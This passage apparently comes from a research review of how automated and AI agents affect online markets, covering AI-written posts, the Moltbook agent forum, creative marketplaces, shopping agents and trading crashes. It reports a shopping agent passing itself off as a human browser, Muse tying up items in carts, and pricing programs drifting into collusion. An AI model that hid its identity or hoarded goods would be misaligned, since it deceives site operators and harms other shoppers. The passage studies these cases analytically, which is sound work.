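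The sample is a bigger concern because it consists of posts seen by people who installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data, and they may follow different accounts from other users. The overall average of 13.8% also depends on how they divided their time between platforms, since about a third of the posts came from LinkedIn. The differences between platforms are large enough that they are probably real, but the exact percentages may not apply to the average user. IBTimes UK's *AI Has Silently Taken Over LinkedIn* reports that another detection company, Originality AI, found that over 54% of longer English-language LinkedIn posts were probably AI-generated. A Pew Research Center study of the wider web, cited by Fortune (2026), found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages collected in July 2026, up from about 2% five years earlier.

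None of these figures measures the adoption share of algorithmic agents. If a manager asks a chatbot for a post, reads it and publishes it, the post counts as AI-written, but no agent was involved because the manager approved it. An agent could also copy text that a person wrote. LinkedIn has sold AI writing tools to its premium subscribers while trying to stop software that posts without the user's involvement. In July 2026 the company told users that it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day, according to Fortune. Those blocked attempts show that many people are trying to automate comments, but not how many of them succeed.

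### The people behind Moltbook's agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum reserved for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion and write manifestos against humanity. Screenshots of their posts spread around the world.

Much of the activity on Moltbook turned out to involve people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. A security flaw also let anyone post as any agent. Even without the flaw, an agent's owner wrote the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting habits, which is why *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agents to programmable personas.

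Li used timing to separate agents acting alone from those that people were prompting. The software that ran most agents woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore calculated, for each agent:

variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, the average is 4, the standard deviation is about 0.6 and the coefficient of variation is 0.16. If its owner prompts it five times in a row and then goes to bed, the gaps might be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. The average is still 4, but the coefficient of variation is 1.5.

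Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second. Li also traced six viral episodes to the agents that started them, none of which was clearly autonomous. Four episodes began with agents that showed signs of human involvement, one followed a suggestion built into the site, and one was unclear.

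The 15.3% figure is probably too low. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, has a variation of about 0.71, which puts it in the middle group even though nobody is prompting it. To stay below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. High variation is harder to explain without prompting, but an unprompted agent could exceed 1 if it posts in bursts when a topic fits its instructions.

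A 44-hour shutdown in early February offered a partial check. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and most of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, as one would expect if their owners were paying close attention. But agents with irregular timing were no more likely than others to post promotional content or other text that Li had expected to reveal human involvement. The finding about the viral episodes is therefore better supported than any exact percentage.

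It also complicates other research on the site. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's norms, much as people do. But an owner who sees a post succeed may prompt the agent to write another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) acknowledges that its author couldn't verify which posts came from autonomous agents.

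There is more agreement that the agents had little back-and-forth. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and that agents returned one another's attention far less often than people do on social networks. *Form Without Function* (2026) also found almost no reciprocity or argument. It reported that agents largely ignored gentle guidance from the site but changed their behaviour overnight when it imposed hard limits. For example, four accounts' share of all comments fell from 32% to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened.

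## Field data from creative marketplaces, question sites and online shops

Image generators are tools rather than algorithmic agents, because a person decides what to make and whether to publish it. But they have produced the best-measured recent case of machine-made goods suddenly entering a market, so they are the closest guide to how cheap supply from agents might affect human producers. Shopping agents add demand rather than supply, and researchers know much less about their effects.

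### A stock-image site admits AI pictures

Stock-image sites license photographs and illustrations to businesses and journalists. Goldberg and Lam studied one of the largest in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025). In December 2022 the site announced that it would let artists sell AI-generated images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site kept these images out of branded content, such as pictures associated with Starbucks or Chanel, because of copyright concerns.

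Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a small market. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare about 1,450 ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names that stayed closed to AI images. Prices couldn't adjust because the site charges the same for every image.

The estimates have changed since 2025. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer ones:

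| Monthly outcome | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

(The introduction to the 2025 version gives smaller increases, of 78% for images and 39% for sales, because it reports logarithmic estimates as if they were percentages.)

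Human artists' sales fell more than their output. In the 2025 version, the share of their new images that sold fell by almost 6 percentage points, which suggests buyers were switching to AI images and not just finding fewer human ones.

The growth in total sales is less certain than the loss to human artists. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had sold but not when, so they assumed it sold in the month the artist published it. When they spread sales over later months instead, the estimated growth in total sales dropped to 13%, while the estimated fall in sales of human-made images barely changed, at 34%.

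Some artists stopped uploading before they faced competition from AI images on the site. In the six months after the announcement, new images fell by about 11% and active artists by about 14%, compared with the branded keywords.

To measure quality, the researchers trained a model on sales from before the change and used it to predict how likely each new image was to sell. By this measure, average quality rose by less than 1% in the 2025 version and by 10% in the 2026 version. Average quality among human-made images also rose slightly, probably because the artists who left were weaker. Because the model was trained on old sales, it can't detect whether buyers later tire of a style.

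The two versions also seem to conflict on variety. The 2025 version reports that AI images increased it, while the 2026 version finds that these images cluster together and that human artists moved into niches. Both can be true, because the 2025 version measures how widely new images spread around a market's old average, and a batch of near-identical images far from that average would raise this measure.

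Human output fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people, where artists need legal releases from their models, and by 23% in other markets. In the 2025 version's estimates, human output fell by 13% in small markets and 25% in large ones, although the paper describes small niche markets as particularly at risk.

Interference could affect all of these results. If artists moved from ordinary keywords to branded ones, the comparison overstates how much human work disappeared. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis, giving more weight to the branded keywords whose images least resembled those in ordinary markets, and got largely similar results.

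### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv, the largest site for anime and manga art, lets visitors view pictures for free. Artists use it to attract an audience and then sell subscriptions, commissions or books. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied what happened on the site after 3 October 2022, when the image generator NovelAI made it easy to produce pictures in this style.

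By November, AI had generated about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. The generator couldn't reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators. The researchers followed about 735,000 people who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of them switched mainly to AI.

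Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. Among illustrators who used their posts to sell things, uploads fell by 14.3%, close to the decline in human output at the stock-image site. The most productive 1% cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least productive half posted about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped beginners with sketches.

Kim and colleagues tested two explanations for the decline. One is that each picture attracted less attention, which gave artists less reason to make another. Using bookmarks on Pixiv as a measure of attention, they found that monthly bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics. Bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already diverged somewhat just before the launch, which the researchers attribute to an unusually large comics fair, so this estimate is less reliable than the one for uploads.

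The other explanation is direct competition from AI images of the same subject. Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art, so the researchers calculated for each major franchise, such as Pokémon:

AI exposure = monthly AI illustrations after the launch / monthly illustrations before it

A franchise that had 1,000 illustrations a month before the launch and 500 AI ones a month afterwards has an exposure of 0.5. The results imply that bookmarks per post in such a franchise fell by about a further 45%, and uploads by a further 7%, compared with a franchise that attracted no AI art. The difference in uploads could be due to chance (p = 0.075). The evidence that AI images drew attention away from human artists is therefore stronger than the evidence that artists posted less as a result.

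The 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI also changed what they drew. They used fewer of the tags that were popular on AI images and worked on more franchises, much as human artists at the stock-image site moved into niches.

Comic artists are an imperfect comparison group. The study overstates the harm to illustrators if viewers tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics, but understates it if AI also discouraged comic artists. The data cover only the first six months after the launch.

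### Banning AI answers on Stack Exchange

Some sites have tried to keep out AI-generated content. Stack Exchange is a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities run largely by volunteer moderators. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, people posted AI-generated answers there, and by April 2023, 18 of the communities had banned them. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of the 18 with 85 similar communities that had no ban.

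The bans raised the number of questions by 13% on average and left the number of answers per question unchanged. But the share of questions with an accepted answer (one the asker marked as the solution) within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points from about 16%. A community with 100 questions a week would then get 113, and about 15 of them would have an accepted answer within eight hours, down from 16. The number without one would rise from 84 to 98.

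To explain why the effects ran both ways, Ma and colleagues asked ChatGPT 1,612 old questions from across the network and had two people rate its answers. In communities where ChatGPT was less reliable, the number of questions rose by more than a fifth after a ban, and quick solutions were about as common as before. People whose questions ChatGPT handled badly had more reason to ask when they could expect a human answer. In communities where ChatGPT was more reliable, the number of questions barely changed, but the share with a quick solution fell by 5 percentage points. The ban had taken away a fast way to write an acceptable answer in those communities.

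The loss of AI-generated answers probably doesn't explain the whole delay. A detection tool flagged only 3.6% of answers as AI-generated, yet quick solutions became about a fifth less common. The tool may have missed many AI answers, or the AI answers may have been unusually fast and useful. But questions also became longer and more subjective after the bans, and such questions take more time to answer.

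Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology. When Ma and colleagues used a method designed for bans that start at different times, they found no clear effect across all communities combined, though both effects remained outside science and technology. AI answers became slightly more common in communities without bans. If some contributors moved there to avoid a ban, the bans affected the comparison group too.

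### arXiv limits submissions

Work that takes little effort to produce can also overwhelm the people who check it. arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before journals review them, relies on moderators to screen submissions. The number of submissions had been growing for years, and in October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

Submissions rose that month anyway. The cap may have reduced the total, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But a cap on each person doesn't limit the moderators' work if more people submit. If twice as many people each submit two papers, the moderators have twice as much to screen even though everyone obeys the rule.

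Limiting how much each person can post works better when a few people account for much of the growth. On Pixiv, newcomers who mainly used AI to make illustrations posted about 15 times a month, while established illustrators posted less than twice. Pixiv restricted large-scale uploads in May 2023, and this kind of limit could considerably reduce AI posts without affecting most human artists.

### How much shopping agents buy

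Many of the growth figures for AI shopping count people who reach a shop through a chatbot, not agents that visit or buy. Adobe, which sells web analytics software, found that AI referrals to retail sites had risen more than 150% in a year, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026).

Traffic from agents themselves has grown faster, from a low base. The security vendor Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise over 45 days, after the release of consumer agents such as Meta's Muse, though agents still made up a small share of traffic (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). The software vendor commercetools said that agent traffic on its platform quadrupled month on month during the shopping week around Black Friday (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*).

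Few of these visits lead to a purchase. The security vendor Cequence examined 281,627 agent visits in mid-October and found that in 85% of them the agent was only reading pages or comparing products (Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*). On Black Friday, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed about one order in 6,150, or 0.016% (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*).

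Those few orders may come mostly from one agent, Muse. The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) reports a finding by the fraud-prevention vendor Forter that Muse placed 53% of agents' orders. If so, one update to Muse could redirect much of the demand from agents, as model updates did in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop.

### Why some shops block agents

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant Muse in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon had already won a court order against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents browsed its site. Parisi (2026) reports that Amazon cited its users' privacy and harm to its advertising business.

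Online shops sell prominent positions to advertisers, but an agent may ignore those positions. Suppose a shop earns $3 on an average order and another $1 from the advertisements the buyer sees. An order from an agent that ignores them brings in $3 instead of $4. If the shop blocks agents, some of their owners will place the order themselves and others will go elsewhere. Admitting agents earns the shop more only if more than a quarter of the owners would otherwise go elsewhere.

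A shop that people visit out of habit can therefore block agents without losing much business, while a little-known shop may gain customers by admitting them. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that Shopify, which provides software for many smaller merchants, has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to agents. Retailers also have some reason to welcome shoppers who use AI. Adobe found that they bring in more revenue per visit, according to *Consumer AI use a boon for the holidays as AI traffic doubles* (Vartabedian, 2026). However, people who consult AI may already be closer to buying.

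Other retailers fall in between. Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others. eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that place orders without human review. In November, Muse stopped retrieving listings for at least one eBay user, but the company denied a blanket ban and did not explain what had happened.

The stated concerns about agents are at least partly real. Fortune (2025) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that rivals' agents often showed incorrect prices and delivery estimates. Agents can also obstruct other shoppers. The Verge found that Muse could hold items at The RealReal, a second-hand designer shop, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. The shop then updated its bot controls.

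But Amazon also runs an agent that buys from other retailers' sites. Some retailers told The Information they believed Amazon's bots were collecting their listings, sometimes with out-of-date product information. Amazon replied that retailers can opt out and that the feature is meant to help them find new customers. Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* concludes that the dispute is mainly about control. That explanation fits Amazon's conduct better than a general objection to agents does.

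### Bots posing as agents, and agents posing as people

A shop that wants to admit some agents and block others has to recognise them. Pogorelec describes a case from Cequence, which sells protection against bots and so has an interest in the problem. In one week of October, attackers posing as a popular consumer agent made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace. All were failed attempts to sign in with stolen passwords. They outnumbered the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week by about three to two.

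In the other case, a real agent looked like a person. The day after a major consumer platform launched an agent in September, a telecom company began receiving visits that appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The agent signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in carts. The speed at which it adopted a browser update exposed it. The company's human customers took about two weeks to install the new version, but this traffic switched almost entirely within 48 hours, as it would if one operator managed all the browsers.

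A count of agents based on the names they give would therefore include the password attack and miss the telecom visitor. Blocking by name has the same weakness, and it gives operators a reason to disguise their agents. Cequence advises shops to judge visitors by what they do, and to save extra checks for payments and account changes.

Nobody has yet measured whether shopping agents change prices in real shops or leave buyers better off, and models of agent-assisted search allow for either result. Agents currently buy too little to visibly change average prices. If they saved their owners 20% on every order they placed, the average price across all orders would fall by about 0.003%. Comparing shops that admit agents with shops that block them would not isolate their effect, because retailers choose their own policies and some agents get past the blocks.

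## Incident reports: crashes and runaway loops

A market can work well on average and still fail badly on a few days. Suppose fast trading saves sellers 2 cents on every $100 of shares, but on one day in a thousand a crash costs them $10 instead. Averaged over the thousand days, sellers still gain about 1 cent per $100. An average across buyers and sellers would not show the crash at all, because buyers gain what sellers lose. This is one reason Tsvetkova and colleagues can list both better liquidity and sudden crashes among the results of algorithmic trading. Incident reports describe the bad days step by step.

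### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented crash hit US shares and futures on 6 May 2010. The US regulators responsible, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated it, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of their report. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied the trading records of every account in the E-mini market, where the crash began. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and one contract was worth about $55,000.

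Prices had been falling since the morning because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 pm in New York, standing orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once before sold that many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account, and that sale took more than five hours.

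High-frequency traders (HFTs) bought many of the first contracts and built up a net holding of about 3,300. They rarely hold more than that, so from 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and the price fell 3% in those four minutes. With few other buyers left, HFTs then traded contracts rapidly among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

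The regulators called this "hot-potato" trading. It mattered because the fund's algorithm used only volume to gauge how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, an algorithm with a 9% target sells about 900 in the next. If traders then resell the same contracts to one another and volume doubles, the algorithm sells about 1,800, even though no new buyers have appeared.

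The 2010 draft of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues gives exact prices:

| New York time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The fund starts selling |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00 | The final plunge begins |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back where it started |

The exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds because the next trade would have moved the price by more than six points. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. The price steadied when trading resumed, and began to climb rapidly a few seconds later.

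Prices of individual shares became most extreme after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally post quotes had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, which left people to decide whether to keep trading. Some wondered if the data were wrong, and others feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Many firms withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price then met stub quotes, which are absurd prices that dealers post only to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

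Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from it. Many came from small investors, including some who had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but they did not cancel sales at half the 2:40 price, which were inside the 60% limit.

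### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded in the 2010 draft of *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders (HFTs) did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile. The more cautious 2017 version reports that HFTs' pattern of trading didn't change as prices fell, and that they didn't take on large positions.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in traders' holdings with changes in the price, second by second, on 6 May and the three days before. During the fall, the relationship stayed much the same for the 16 accounts they classed as HFTs but changed for slower market makers. The slower firms also held the contracts they had bought until after the pause. According to the draft, these firms appeared to have lost significant sums, while HFTs made money.

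HFTs can make a crash worse even if they trade as usual. An HFT that resells a contract within seconds does no harm if a pension fund is about to buy it, but adds to the selling if no such buyer is coming. The HFTs' normal trading also included what looks like sniping. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of the purchases that accepted a seller's standing offer, but 58% of the last 100 such purchases before the best offer rose.

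HFTs' net sales of 2,000 contracts were small compared with the 80,000 that long-term investors sold between 2:32 and 2:45, of which long-term buyers took only about 50,000. HFTs never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the remaining 30,000 without trading very differently. But standing orders to buy fell to fewer than 1,050 contracts just before the pause, and in a market that thin even modest selling can move the price. The records therefore support the claim that HFTs amplified the crash, but they don't show how far the price would have fallen without HFTs.

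The mutual fund's role is also disputed. The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said its trades made up about 1% of the day's volume and that the market would normally absorb them easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants also doubted that the sale caused the crash. But a share of the day's volume is a poor measure because the fund sold within 20 minutes. Its order was worth more than all the standing buy orders when the selling began.

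The timing of the sales is a better argument in the fund's defense. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while the price was rising. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery, so the sale alone can't explain the fall. The price rose anyway because buyers had returned, with long-term buyers taking more than 110,000 contracts in the 23 minutes after the pause.

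Another explanation is that the links between markets broke. Arbitrageurs normally buy where a price is low and resell where it is higher, which connects a seller in one market with buyers in another. Menkveld (2017) explains that if they stop, a large seller can sell only to local buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call suggestive evidence for this in *The flash crash*. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices diverged across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to fall.

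The theory predicts that order of events, but gaps between venues could also be an early symptom of whatever caused the fall. Arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were still buying the E-mini and selling shares as the E-mini fell, so the link between the two markets had not broken entirely. The evidence on fragmentation is more persuasive for individual securities. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that measures of how widely trading was spread across venues help explain the most extreme price moves.

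In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a UK futures trader. US authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing large sell orders with no intention of trading. According to the CFTC's complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, this conduct "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) presents the spoofing as part of the trigger, but the regulators' 2010 summary doesn't mention it. Sarao's plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders, but not how much further prices fell because of them.

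Large, hurried sales have also accompanied crashes without high-frequency trading. Kyle and Obizhaeva list several, including the 1987 crash, when investors using a strategy called portfolio insurance sold futures and baskets of shares as prices dropped. In January 2008, as share prices fell worldwide, the French bank Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros of futures that a rogue trader had bought. A big enough order can probably overwhelm any market that is short of buyers. Automation left less time to react in 2010, when the E-mini lost the last 1.3% before the pause in about a second.

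### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its software for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones for the exchanges. The old code had once done this job, using a counter to stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code.

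In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Knight reused the flag, or software switch, that had activated the old code, and planned to delete the old code at the same time. From 27 July it installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The exchange's programme didn't open until 1 August, so Knight couldn't see the new code handle the programme's orders during the staged installation.

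When those orders arrived, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on the old code, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares, an average of almost 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

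Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error and named the old code, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

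Knight lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million fine was the first under the SEC's market-access rule. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%. Traders selling a stock that Knight was buying got a better price than usual, while other buyers paid more.

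Knight had a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but didn't consider whether others could also send mistaken orders.

### A $23 million book about flies

A runaway loop can occur without a large order or a programming error. In 2011 a member of a biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on how flies develop. Two sellers offered one, and the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, describes how he watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them.

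About once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's. A few hours later the rival, bordeebook, set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Starting from the first prices the laboratory saw, the loop runs as follows:

| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First prices seen | $1,730,000 | $2,198,000 |
| profnath reprices | $2,194,000 | $2,198,000 |
| bordeebook reprices | $2,194,000 | $2,788,000 |
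| profnath reprices | $2,783,000 | $2,788,000 |
| bordeebook reprices | $2,783,000 | $3,537,000 |

Each full round multiplies both prices by the product of the two factors:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

The prices therefore rose by about 27% a round. Over ten rounds, bordeebook's price rose from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. At the same rate of growth, bordeebook's price would reach its peak again in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

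Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Profnath's undercutting by 0.17% was ordinary competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a higher price to make a profit. The prices keep rising whenever the product of the two factors is above 1, which with profnath's rule means any markup over about 0.17%. If bordeebook had added only 0.1%, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

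The harm was probably slight, because Amazon also listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54. A maximum price in either program would have ended the loop. The same pricing rules could do more damage with a product that buyers need urgently and can't get elsewhere, particularly if the price stopped rising at a level that looked high but plausible.

### Price jumps in less than a second

Johnson and colleagues (2013) looked for much smaller events and reported thousands of price jumps in US shares that each lasted less than about a second, too short for a person to react. They argue, as quoted by Chiodo and Müller, that these jumps are consistent with competition among "crowds" of predatory algorithms, and that the spread of the jumps showed "an intriguing correlation" with the start of the 2008 financial collapse. On this reading, markets behave in a fundamentally different way at speeds where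 only machines can trade.

The jumps are easier to accept than this explanation of them. A person can cause one by sending a single order large enough to take every offer near the current price, as the order for Microsoft shares did on a small scale. The speed of a jump therefore doesn't show that several algorithms were reacting to one another.

A rising count of price jumps is also ambiguous. If one trade in a million causes a jump, ten times as many trades will produce ten times as many jumps, even though trading is no more fragile. Frightened investors also withdraw orders, which makes prices easier to move and could have produced more jumps in 2008 without predatory algorithms. Better evidence for a new regime would be a rise in jumps per trade in equally calm markets, together with records showing that different firms' programs had triggered one another.

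### Newer agents

The flash crash, Knight's losses and the book loop all predate language-model agents. In a milder case from 2026, Muse could tie up items at The RealReal. The cause was also simpler, because one agent working for one user could do this without any other program responding.

A loop between language-model agents could be harder to reconstruct. Eisen could work out both sellers' rules from a few days of public prices because each rule was a single number that never changed. A language-model agent's next price may depend on its instructions, its notes and the wording of a message from another agent. An investigator would have to get those records from every firm involved and find out which version of each model was running.

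### Which failures get recorded

Dramatic failures are much more likely to be recorded than quiet ones. Eisen's laboratory found the book loop only because it wanted a copy, and Eisen thought there had to be others. Two repricers that settled at a price 10% too high would have attracted no attention. Flash crashes have recurred. Kirilenko and colleagues mention one in US government bonds in October 2014, and INSEAD Knowledge lists another in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. We can't calculate a crash rate from these examples, because nobody counts the times a large order met a thin market without causing a crash.

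Cases also lack a proper comparison group. For the flash crash, the closest comparison is the fund company's earlier sale of a similar size, which suggests that size alone wasn't the problem. But that sale was slower and used different algorithms, and there may have been more buyers, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

People who explain a failure often have a stake in which explanation is accepted. Waddell & Reed had its reputation to protect, and the CFTC was bringing a case against Sarao when it linked spoofing to the 2010 flash crash. Even the detailed account of Knight's failure comes from a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

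## Which effects were foreseen

Researchers at IBM warned that online booksellers might set off an endless pricing loop. Eleven years later, two repricing programs pushed the price of a book about flies past $23 million. A forecast published before the event is better evidence of understanding than an explanation written afterwards, because the forecaster couldn't adjust it to fit the result. But it can be right about the direction of an effect and badly wrong about its size or timing.

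### Price wars between programs

In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) expected the economy and the internet to merge "over the course of the next decade", with billions of software agents buying and selling. They thought shoppers would use programs to compare prices, and sellers would need their own programs to keep up. In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart also expected sellers to come to rely on automated pricing.

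Kephart and colleagues simulated a market with five sellers, each using a program to set its price. Half the buyers compared all five prices, a quarter compared two, and a quarter looked at only one. The most a buyer would pay ranged evenly from zero to 1, which we can treat as a dollar, and supplying the good cost nothing. In the version that produced price wars, each program chose the price that would earn its seller the most as long as rivals kept theirs the same.

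The programs undercut one another until the price reached about 2 cents. With 100 buyers, the cheapest seller attracts 65 of them and takes about $1.27 at that price. A seller that charges 50 cents keeps only the five buyers who see no other price, half of whom buy, and takes $1.25. Once the price falls slightly further, 50 cents pays better. One seller jumps to that price, the others undercut it, and the cycle starts again. (The paper puts the cheapest seller's share at 80%, but its assumptions imply 65%, which also matches its turning point.)

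Musolff later found repricing algorithms on Amazon whose prices cycled in much the same way. Such price wars don't necessarily lead to low prices, since the simulated sellers earned two-thirds of what a cartel would have.

Kephart and colleagues also found that the fastest seller earned the most, and wrote that "an arms race in re-pricing rate seems inevitable." Trading firms did compete on speed, but many shops didn't. Two decades later, some large online retailers still changed prices about once a week, and Brown and MacKay's model shows why a slow seller may prefer to stay slow.

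The forecast of a pricing loop was closer, since it identified the danger but not how it would happen. The IBM researchers imagined two booksellers that each checked the other's price before setting their own, so neither ever set one. The sellers in 2011 did set prices, which rose by 27% a round.

Kephart and colleagues were most far-sighted about advertising. Price-comparison sites earned money from advertisements and commissions, but a bookseller's program might check a million prices a day without reading an advertisement or buying anything. They expected the sites to respond by charging a fraction of a cent for each comparison. Amazon has since blocked shopping agents, citing harm to its advertising business among other reasons. In 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that websites would charge bots for access, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the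 web's future is "pay to crawl"*.

The general timetable was much too fast. A quarter of a century later, agents still placed only about one Black Friday order in 6,150.

The paper also contains an early example of what economists now worry about most, in which two sellers using Q-learning earned 97% of the most they could have made together. Kephart and colleagues called the result mutually beneficial, though it benefited the sellers and not their customers. At the time, they saw price wars as the problem and programs that looked ahead as a possible cure. Tesauro and Kephart (2000), in *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in agent economies*, likewise proposed programs that predict rivals' responses, because short-sighted ones often fell into endless price wars.

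### Collusion and its sceptics

Legal scholars were the first to present high prices as the main danger. In a 2015 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, and a 2016 book, *Virtual Competition*, Ezrachi and Stucke described several ways software might help firms collude. Competitors might all use one supplier's algorithm, as many landlords later used RealPage's. Each firm might separately adopt a program that reacts predictably to rivals, which would make high prices easier to sustain. Or programs might learn on their own to keep prices high. Sethi still used two of these categories to organise a law article in 2026.

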